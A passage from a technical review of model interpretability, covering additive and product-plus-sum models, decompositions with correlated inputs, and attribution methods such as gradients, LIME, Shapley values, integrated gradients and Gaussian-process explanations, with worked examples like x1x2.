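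Missing interactions can't fully explain the results in those three rows, because a linear model, which also has no interactions, was more accurate than the orthogonal model in all three. The more likely cause is a problem with the fitting or with the preliminary step in which Lu and colleagues transform each input to a roughly normal distribution. An analyst should at least compare such a model's error with the errors of a linear model and a flexible model before relying on its plots.

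### A product plus a sum

Wang tries to include interactions between all the inputs and still draw only curves. The model has the form

$$f(x) = \prod_j m_j(x_j) + \sum_j a_j(x_j),$$

so each input has two curves, one in the product and one in the sum. In the main version, every curve is a small neural network. In Wang's tests, this version predicted better than the neural additive models, especially in regression.

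If all the inputs except $x_j$ are fixed, the prediction becomes

$$\alpha\,m_j(x_j) + a_j(x_j) + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the product of the other inputs' factors and $\beta$ is a constant. All the ICE curves for $x_j$ are therefore blends of the same two shapes. Wang plots ten of them, with $\alpha$ going in even steps from its lowest to its highest value. This is much tidier than hundreds of unrelated ICE curves.

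But neither of an input's two curves can be read on its own. In a model of Californian house prices, the housing-age curve mostly rises in the product and tends to fall in the sum. Whether predicted prices rise with age depends on $\alpha$, and therefore on all the other inputs. Wang concedes that the model offers only "semi-global interpretability".

The curves can also trade places. If only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, then for any number $c$

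$$m_1m_2 + a_1 = m_1(m_2 + c) + (a_1 - c\,m_1),$$

so infinitely many sets of curves give the same predictions. Wang rescales each factor to equal 1 when its input is zero, but this does not remove the ambiguity.

The model also can't represent every combination of interactions, so the claim that it covers interactions between all the inputs needs qualifying. For example, it can't represent $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. The mixed derivative of this function with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1 everywhere. In Wang's model, that derivative is $m_1'm_2'm_3m_4$, which is constant only if $m_3$ and $m_4$ are constant, and then $x_3$ and $x_4$ can't interact. A model with surfaces for pairs of inputs can represent this function.

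### When the inputs are correlated

The zero-mean conditions give a unique decomposition only if the inputs are independent. With correlated inputs, the data may not determine which term an effect belongs to, even if the model follows strict rules.

In Kandola's mileage models that minimise squared error, for example, engine displacement has its own curve in 35 of 50 splits and horsepower in 2. With an error measure that ignores small deviations, displacement has a curve in 8 splits and horsepower in 20. Larger engines tend to be more powerful, so either input can partly substitute for the other. Kandola calls the selection highly consistent. This is true of weight and year, which have curves in all 100 models, but not of displacement and horsepower.

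Correlation between inputs can also lead a model to include interactions that don't exist. In another artificial problem with three inputs, the output depends only on $x_1$, but the model selected a surface for $x_1$ and $x_2$ in all ten data sets. A related method makes the same mistake, and Kandola suggests that the correlation between the inputs may be responsible.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes independent inputs. Transforming each input separately doesn't remove the correlations between them. The variance shares therefore describe a population in which the inputs vary independently, and they depend partly on predictions for input combinations that may never occur.

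Hooker proposed a decomposition for dependent inputs in 2007. It averages over the actual joint distribution, and requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of that term's inputs. For two inputs, the surface has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{12} \mid x_1] = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[f_{12} \mid x_2] = 0,$$

and the two curves must have mean zero. Together with the constant, the curves are then the best additive approximation to $f$ for the cases that actually occur. The terms are unique as long as neither input determines the other. For independent inputs, this is the ordinary decomposition.

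For $x_1x_2$ with standard normal inputs and correlation $\rho$, the constant is $\rho$ and the curve for $x_1$ is

$$f_1(x_1) = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_1^2 - 1).$$

With a correlation of 0.9, this is about $0.50(x_1^2-1)$, close to the centred accumulated local effect of $0.45(x_1^2-1)$. The partial dependence curve is flat. The curve for $x_2$ has the same form as the one for $x_1$, and together the two explain 98.9% of the variance, though they would explain none of it if the inputs were independent.

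The inputs also no longer have well-defined individual shares of the variance, because the two curves are now correlated. About 44% of the variance of $f$ comes from their covariance, and there is no obvious way to divide it between the inputs. Sobol indices for correlated inputs therefore need an additional convention.

The decomposition gives definite terms for a known $f$, but it can't show whether the model has learned the right $f$. In this example, the function $x_1x_2$ and its additive approximation typically differ by only 0.14 where there are data, while the output has a standard deviation of 1.35. With moderate noise and few examples, fitting a sparse model could easily produce either one. At (2, 2) the two functions predict 4 and 3.9, but at (2, −2) they predict −4 and 3.9.

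## Explaining a single prediction

Plots of $f$ show how predictions vary over many cases, but sometimes people need an explanation of a single prediction. A bank customer may want to know why their predicted risk of default is high, or a metallurgist may want to know why the model predicts that a particular weld will be brittle. An attribution divides a single prediction into contributions from each input.

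The function $f = x_1x_2$ shows how the common methods differ. Let the inputs be independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and take the case (0.8, 0.5). Its prediction is 0.4, while the average prediction is 0. The slices at the means are flat, so they do not explain the difference.

### The slope at the case

The gradient is the simplest explanation. It lists the slope of $f$ in each input at the case $x^*$:

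$$\nabla f(x^*) = \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x^*), \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}(x^*)\Big).$$

The gradient of $x_1x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, which is (0.5, 0.8) for the case $x_1 = 0.8$, $x_2 = 0.5$. Raising $x_1$ alone by 0.1 raises the prediction by 0.05, and raising $x_2$ alone by 0.1 raises it by 0.08. Each component of the gradient is also the slope of the case's ICE curve for that variable at its observed value.

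The gradient describes the effect of only very small changes. In Goldstein's function, the slope for $x_2$ jumps from −5 to 5 as $x_3$ rises through zero. At $x_2 = 0.5$ and $x_3 = 0.1$, the gradient for $x_3$ is zero, yet lowering $x_3$ by slightly more than 0.1 lowers the prediction by about 5.

The slopes also do not divide the prediction between the inputs. For the case (0.8, 0.5), multiplying each slope by its input's distance from the mean gives 0.4 for both inputs, and the sum, 0.8, is twice the prediction.

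### A simple model fitted around the case

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", looks at a wider neighbourhood. It generates artificial cases $z_i$ around $x^*$, runs them through $f$ and fits a linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to the cases closest to $x^*$. In its simplest form, it chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi(z_i)\Big[f(z_i) - b_0 - \sum_j b_j z_{ij}\Big]^2,$$

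where $\pi(z_i)$ is the weight. The slopes $b_j$ are the explanation.

If the weighted cases form a bell-shaped cloud around $x^*$ with independent inputs, each slope is the average gradient over the cloud. For $x_1x_2$ the result is (0.5, 0.8) again, however wide the cloud is. For the case from Goldstein's function, the slope for $x_3$ is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.03, 12.1 with 0.1, and 3.9 with 0.5. The slope is largest at the middle width because a narrow cloud hardly reaches the jump and a wide one spreads it over a long distance. The analyst has to choose the width, and there is no single correct choice.

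### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the inputs are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. Start with no known inputs, so that $v$ is the average prediction, then add the inputs one at a time and record how much each one changes $v$. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

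$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The inputs of $x_1x_2$ can be added in two orders. If $x_1$ comes first, the expected prediction stays at 0 because $x_2$ still averages zero, and adding $x_2$ then raises it to 0.4. If $x_2$ comes first, the whole increase comes from adding $x_1$. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.2.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that only this division has:

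- The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
- Two inputs that always change $v$ by the same amount get equal shares.
- An input that never changes $v$ gets nothing.
- If a game is the sum of two others, so are its Shapley values.

LIME and Shapley values explain different things. If a model predicts the probability that a driver will crash, Shapley values explain how the prediction for one driver differs from the average over everyone with a licence, while LIME explains how it differs from the average over similar drivers.

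The next table adds two more cases for $x_1x_2$.

| Case | Prediction | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| (−0.8, −0.5) | 0.4 | (−0.5, −0.8) | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| (0.8, −0.5) | −0.4 | (−0.5, 0.8) | −0.2 and −0.2 |

Unlike the flat slices, the gradient and LIME show that both inputs affect the prediction at (0.8, 0.5), and the Shapley values show that both contributed to raising it above the average. But these results apply only to this case. The Shapley values in the second row are the same as in the first, although raising either input there lowers the prediction. A positive Shapley value therefore doesn't mean that a higher input would give a higher prediction.

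A single attribution doesn't reveal the interaction either, because the additive function $0.25x_1 + 0.4x_2$ has the same Shapley values at (0.8, 0.5). With independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its own curve from the functional ANOVA decomposition, plus half of each two-input term that includes it, a third of each three-input term, and so on, all evaluated at the case being explained. The total alone doesn't show how much each term contributed.

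With 14 inputs there are 16,384 sets of known inputs, and each needs its own average. Aas and colleagues consider the exact calculation impractical beyond about ten inputs. Kernel SHAP, a popular approximation, rewrites the calculation as a weighted regression over the sets and samples only some of them. Sampling works because the weights are very uneven. For example, with ten inputs, a set of five known inputs has a seventieth of the weight of a set of one.

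### The baseline as a new anchor point

An attribution explains a difference, so the analyst must choose what to compare the case with. The simplest choice is a single baseline case $x'$, whose values replace the unknown inputs. With two inputs, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is then the average of two changes in the prediction as $x_1$ moves from $x_1'$ to $x_1^*$, one along the slice through the baseline and the other along the slice through the case. The attribution therefore depends on the choice of baseline, just as a slice plot depends on its anchor point.

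Integrated gradients are another way to use a baseline. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the formula as

$$(x_j - x_j')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the case, then multiplies each component by the change in that input. For $x_1x_2$ it agrees with the Shapley values for any single baseline, but the two don't agree in general. For $x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are ½ and ½, while integrated gradients gives ⅓ and ⅔.

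The contributions at (0.8, 0.5) depend heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline for $x_1x_2$ | Prediction there | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the means | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Average over inputs between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average over inputs between 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |

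Using the means as a baseline can again produce an impossible case, such as a weld made half by one process and half by another. Averaging over many real cases avoids this, but the analyst still has to choose the population they come from. In the last row, $x_2$ is assigned zero because 0.5 happens to be its average in that population.

### Two ways to leave an input out

When the inputs are correlated, there are two common ways to define $v(S)$. Let $X_{\bar S}$ be the unknown inputs. One option is to draw them from their overall distribution, whatever the values of the known inputs:

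$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S^*, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The other is to condition on the known inputs, which means averaging over cases that share their values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S^*\big].$$

With one known input, the first is the partial dependence curve at the case, and the second is the marginal plot. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional version, researchers now call the results "marginal" and "conditional" Shapley values. These names are confusing because "marginal" Shapley values use partial dependence, not the marginal plot.

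Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with two inputs that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Their function, $f = x_1$, does not use $x_2$. The table covers the case where both inputs are 1, for this function and two others. For all three functions, the prediction is ½ above average.

| Function | Shares with overall draws | Shares with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
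| $x_2$ | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

The three functions make identical predictions for every case that can occur. Conditioning uses only such cases, so it can't distinguish the functions. Overall draws can distinguish them, but only by evaluating them at impossible combinations like (1, 0).

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend overall draws with a causal argument. They distinguish a property of a real object from the number that someone enters into the program. The entered numbers cause the program's output, whatever causes what in the world. To find the effect of one number, we should therefore set it without changing the distribution of the others. Conditioning changes that distribution, so it can credit an input that the program never uses. This doesn't contradict the rule that an input without any effect gets no credit,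 because the rule covers only inputs that never change $v$. Under conditioning, learning $x_2$ changes $v$ because it reveals $x_1$.

The main argument for conditioning is that overall draws, like slices, can produce input combinations outside the data, so the explanation of an ordinary case may depend on extrapolation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditioning, and notes that the resulting values reflect the information an input carries rather than its role in the formula.

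Both sides have supported their position with simulations. Aas and colleagues trained boosted trees on data with ten correlated, skewed inputs, nine of which affected the output through step functions. The average error of the estimated Shapley values, compared with the true conditional ones, was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP with overall draws and 0.199 for their best method. That method averages over similar training cases when up to three inputs are known, and assumes a normal distribution when more are known.

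Janzing and colleagues used linear functions and took an input's correct contribution to be its weight times its distance from its mean. They tested artificial data with three and ten inputs, and models of randomly chosen smartphone measurements. Overall draws gave the smaller errors. But for a linear function, the contribution they took as correct is exactly the Shapley value with overall draws. Aas and colleagues likewise used the conditional value as their target. These experiments measure how well each method estimates its own target, so they can't settle which target is right.

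Choosing between conditional and overall draws can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues modelled mortgage default from 28 properties of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, a group of related inputs raised the predicted risk more than any other group with conditional draws, but lowered it the most with overall draws.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. For explaining a bank's decision, it favours overall draws, which are "true to the model". The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and replaced as many as ten of them with their means in that order. The ranking from overall draws reduced the predicted log-odds of default much more than the ranking from conditional draws. This had to happen because the model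 is linear in log-odds, so each Shapley value from overall draws equals the amount that setting that input to its mean would remove. The test still confirms that conditional values are a poor guide to changing a model's output.

For scientific discovery, they favour conditioning, which is "true to the data". They used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response, the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only some of a group of correlated genes. Conditional values spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40. However, overall draws worked about as well when the linear model was fitted with a different penalty, one that spreads the weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing to compute the conditional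 values took six hours.

Conditional attributions can give credit to variables the model doesn't use, which can be useful or confusing. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the attribution, it received a share of the credit even though the model didn't use it. Such credit could help expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive characteristic, though the researchers concede that ordinary correlations can also produce it. Including body mass index also lowered the other variables' shares, although the model had not changed, so conditional attributions depend partly on which unused variables the analyst includes.

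*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults in both options. One is that conditioning requires an additional model of how the inputs are related. With 14 inputs, there are 16,382 conditional distributions to estimate, which is a lot for the 100 training welds of Bhadeshia and colleagues. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also counts this as a disadvantage.

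*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to unify the two versions by splitting the values into parts, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes newer definitions of $v$ that account for dependent inputs in other ways. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools use overall draws by default.

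*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) associates overall draws with debugging a model, and conditioning with predictive importance in the observed population. The same division makes sense for slice-plot users. A user needs overall draws and a check for extrapolation to learn how the network uses silicon, but needs conditioning to learn what silicon indicates about the plate. Neither method shows what would happen to the plate if the factory added silicon.

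### Attributions from Gaussian processes

Standard attribution methods don't use the error bars that Gaussian processes provide. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2020), in *Gaussian Process Regression with Local Explanation*, build the explanation into the model. Their method, GPX, predicts with a linear formula whose weights change from case to case:

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j(x)\,x_j.$$

Each weight function $w_j$ has its own Gaussian process prior, so similar cases get similar weights. The contribution of input $j$ is $w_j(x)\,x_j$. The contributions add up to the prediction, and each has an error bar.

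They tested GPX on eight data sets, with five random splits of each. To measure "faithfulness", they removed one input at a time and computed the correlation between the change in the prediction and the input's contribution. The table shows four of the data sets. Its Shapley and LIME scores are for explanations of an ordinary Gaussian process.

| Data set | Squared error, GPX | Squared error, ordinary Gaussian process | Faithfulness, GPX | Faithfulness, Shapley | Faithfulness, LIME |
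|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Abalone | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Fish | 0.370 | 0.375 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Wine | 0.579 | 0.605 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

GPX was also faster. On a set of handwritten digits, training and explaining took 30 seconds, compared with 161 seconds for LIME and 44 minutes for Kernel SHAP.

The data determine only the sum of the contributions, so the prior decides how to divide it. For $x_1x_2$, the weights $(x_2, 0)$, $(0, x_1)$ and $(x_2/2, x_1/2)$ all give the same predictions. With the symmetrical choice, the case (0.8, 0.5) has contributions of 0.2 and 0.2, but its weights are 0.25 and 0.4, half the true slopes. Raising $x_1$ also changes the weight of $x_2$, and the weight of $x_1$ doesn't include that effect. For the same reason, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the prediction by 0.4, not by the 0.2 that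 $x_1$ contributes.

GPX also has a built-in baseline. Yoshikawa and Iwata rescale the inputs and the output to have mean zero. At the mean point every $x_j$ is zero, so the formula always predicts the average output there. If the output follows a U-shaped curve as an input varies, the correct prediction at the mean point can be far below average, and GPX can't produce it. The accuracy tests would hardly reveal this, because few cases are average in every input.

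Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2024), in *Explainable Attribution using Additive Gaussian Processes*, use the orthogonal additive model, whose curves and surfaces already satisfy the zero-mean conditions. They explain why a prediction changed between two cases. With two inputs, let $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_{12}$ be the changes in the two curves and the surface. The contributions are

$$\psi_1 = \delta_1 + \tfrac12\delta_{12}, \qquad \psi_2 = \delta_2 + \tfrac12\delta_{12}.$$

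The model gives formulas for both the mean and the variance of each contribution, so the calculation needs no sampling. The variance of $\psi_1$, for example, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\delta_1) + \tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(\delta_{12}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\delta_1, \delta_{12}).$$

They demonstrated the method on artificial data from $x_1^2 + 2x_2 - x_1x_2$ plus noise. After they shifted the distribution of $x_1$, the method correctly attributed almost all of the change in the output to $x_1$.

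Splitting the surface equally between the two inputs can produce odd results for single cases, though. For $x_1x_2$ with inputs between −1 and 1, suppose a case moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5). The prediction falls by 0.5, and the formula attributes half of the fall to $x_1$, which hasn't changed. Shapley values with (1, 1) as the baseline attribute all of it to $x_2$. The formula subtracts two attributions that each start from the population average, so its result depends on that average even when both cases are known.

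### Explanations that vary across a Bayesian network

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, apply gradients to the error bar as well as the prediction. They split the error bar into modelling uncertainty and noise. If $\sigma$ is either part, the sensitivity to input $j$ is

$$I_j = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big|\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial x_j}(x_i)\Big|,$$

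averaged over $N$ test cases. Without the averaging, the same derivative explains a single case, because it shows which input would widen the error bar most if it changed slightly.

In an artificial test with 500 points from

$$y = 7\sin x_1 + 3\,|\cos(x_2/2)|\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, the method attributed the modelling uncertainty to $x_1$ and the noise to $x_2$, as it should. They then tried eight real data sets. One describes a ship's gas turbine, and two of its inputs, the temperature and pressure of the incoming air, never vary in the data. The prediction hardly depended on either, but the modelling uncertainty was highly sensitive to both. A slice for either input would therefore be nearly flat, and only its error bars would show that the model has no evidence for the flat line.

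The explanation can also be uncertain, because each possible setting of a Bayesian network's weights has its own gradient at a given case. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) draw a sample of networks, explain the same prediction with each one, and study how the explanations vary. They prove that the average gradient equals the gradient of the average prediction. Low percentiles of the explanations show which inputs are relevant in nearly all the networks, and high percentiles add inputs that are relevant in only a few.

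Their experiments classify images, so the inputs are pixels. In one test, they placed handwritten digits on random photographs and sampled 100 explanations for each of 10,000 images. With an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, practically all the positive relevance at the 5th percentile fell on the digit but covered little of it. The 95th percentile covered much more of the digit, with 77% of the relevance falling on it. In a test on lung tissue, they measured how well the explanations located cancer cells that experts had marked. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the average explanation scored 0.66 and the 95th percentile scored 0.72, with a spread of about 0.17 between images.

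The method doesn't depend on the type of output, so it could also explain a regression committee like MacKay's. But taking percentiles separately for each input can hide a pattern. Suppose two inputs are nearly equal in the data, and half of the networks have learned $f = x_1$ and the rest $f = x_2$. The average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), the 5th percentiles are (0, 0), and the 95th percentiles are (1, 1). No network has any of these gradients, and they don't show that the two slopes add up to 1 in every network. Bykov and colleagues also suggest clustering the explanations, which would recover both solutions here.
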